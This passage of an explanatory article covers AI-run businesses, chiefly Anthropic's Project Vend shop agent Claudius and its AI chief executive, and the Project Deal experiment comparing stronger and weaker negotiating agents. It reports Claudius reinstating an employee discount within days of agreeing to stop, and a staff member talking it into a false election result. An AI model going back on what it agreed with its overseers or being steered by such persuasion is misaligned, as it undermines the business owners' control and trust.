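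Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers, and brought the discount back within days of agreeing to stop. Claudius could find an obscure supplier quickly, but it lacked the political skill to notice when people were taking advantage of it.

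The business did better in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), with few losing weeks and growth to four machines in three cities. But newer models were only one of several changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making a promise. Anthropic counts these checks among the most useful changes. The staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Because of these other changes, the improvement doesn't show how much a more intelligent model is worth.

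A second AI agent, added as chief executive, was little help. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Extra copies of a model are most useful for doing separate jobs or handling more customers, and much less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

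Other trials were small or went badly. Seven real machines had taken just over $14,000 in total sales, before costs, by August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). An AI-run shop that Anthropic handed to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

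People kept the real authority in all these shops. Claudius needed a human's approval for every payment. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, a staff member persuaded Claudius that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers took the post back from him. Giving an AI system control of a company's bank account and the right to hire would be a very different test.

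### Strong and weak agents in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) isolated the effect of the model, whereas Project Vend changed the model and its tools together. Sixty-nine employees each had $100 to spend and told Claude what they would like to buy and sell. AI agents then haggled for them, without human involvement until people handed over the goods. In two of the four runs, employees were randomly assigned an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

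Agents running Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than agents running Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. Each person took part in about five deals in the run that counted, so the better prices would have been worth roughly $14 to each of them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

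This comparison is the best evidence that a more capable model earns more, because it used the same people and possessions for both models. But the market was small and made up of colleagues, and a comparison of only two models can't show whether the gain levels off as models improve.

The advantage also depends on the opponent. Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents, though some of that gap may come from differences in the items sold. Still, the seller gains from a higher price only what the buyer loses, so nobody would have an advantage on price if everyone switched to the stronger model.

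People with the weaker agent would have to notice that they were losing before they could do anything about it, but they rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have picked Opus about one time in six.
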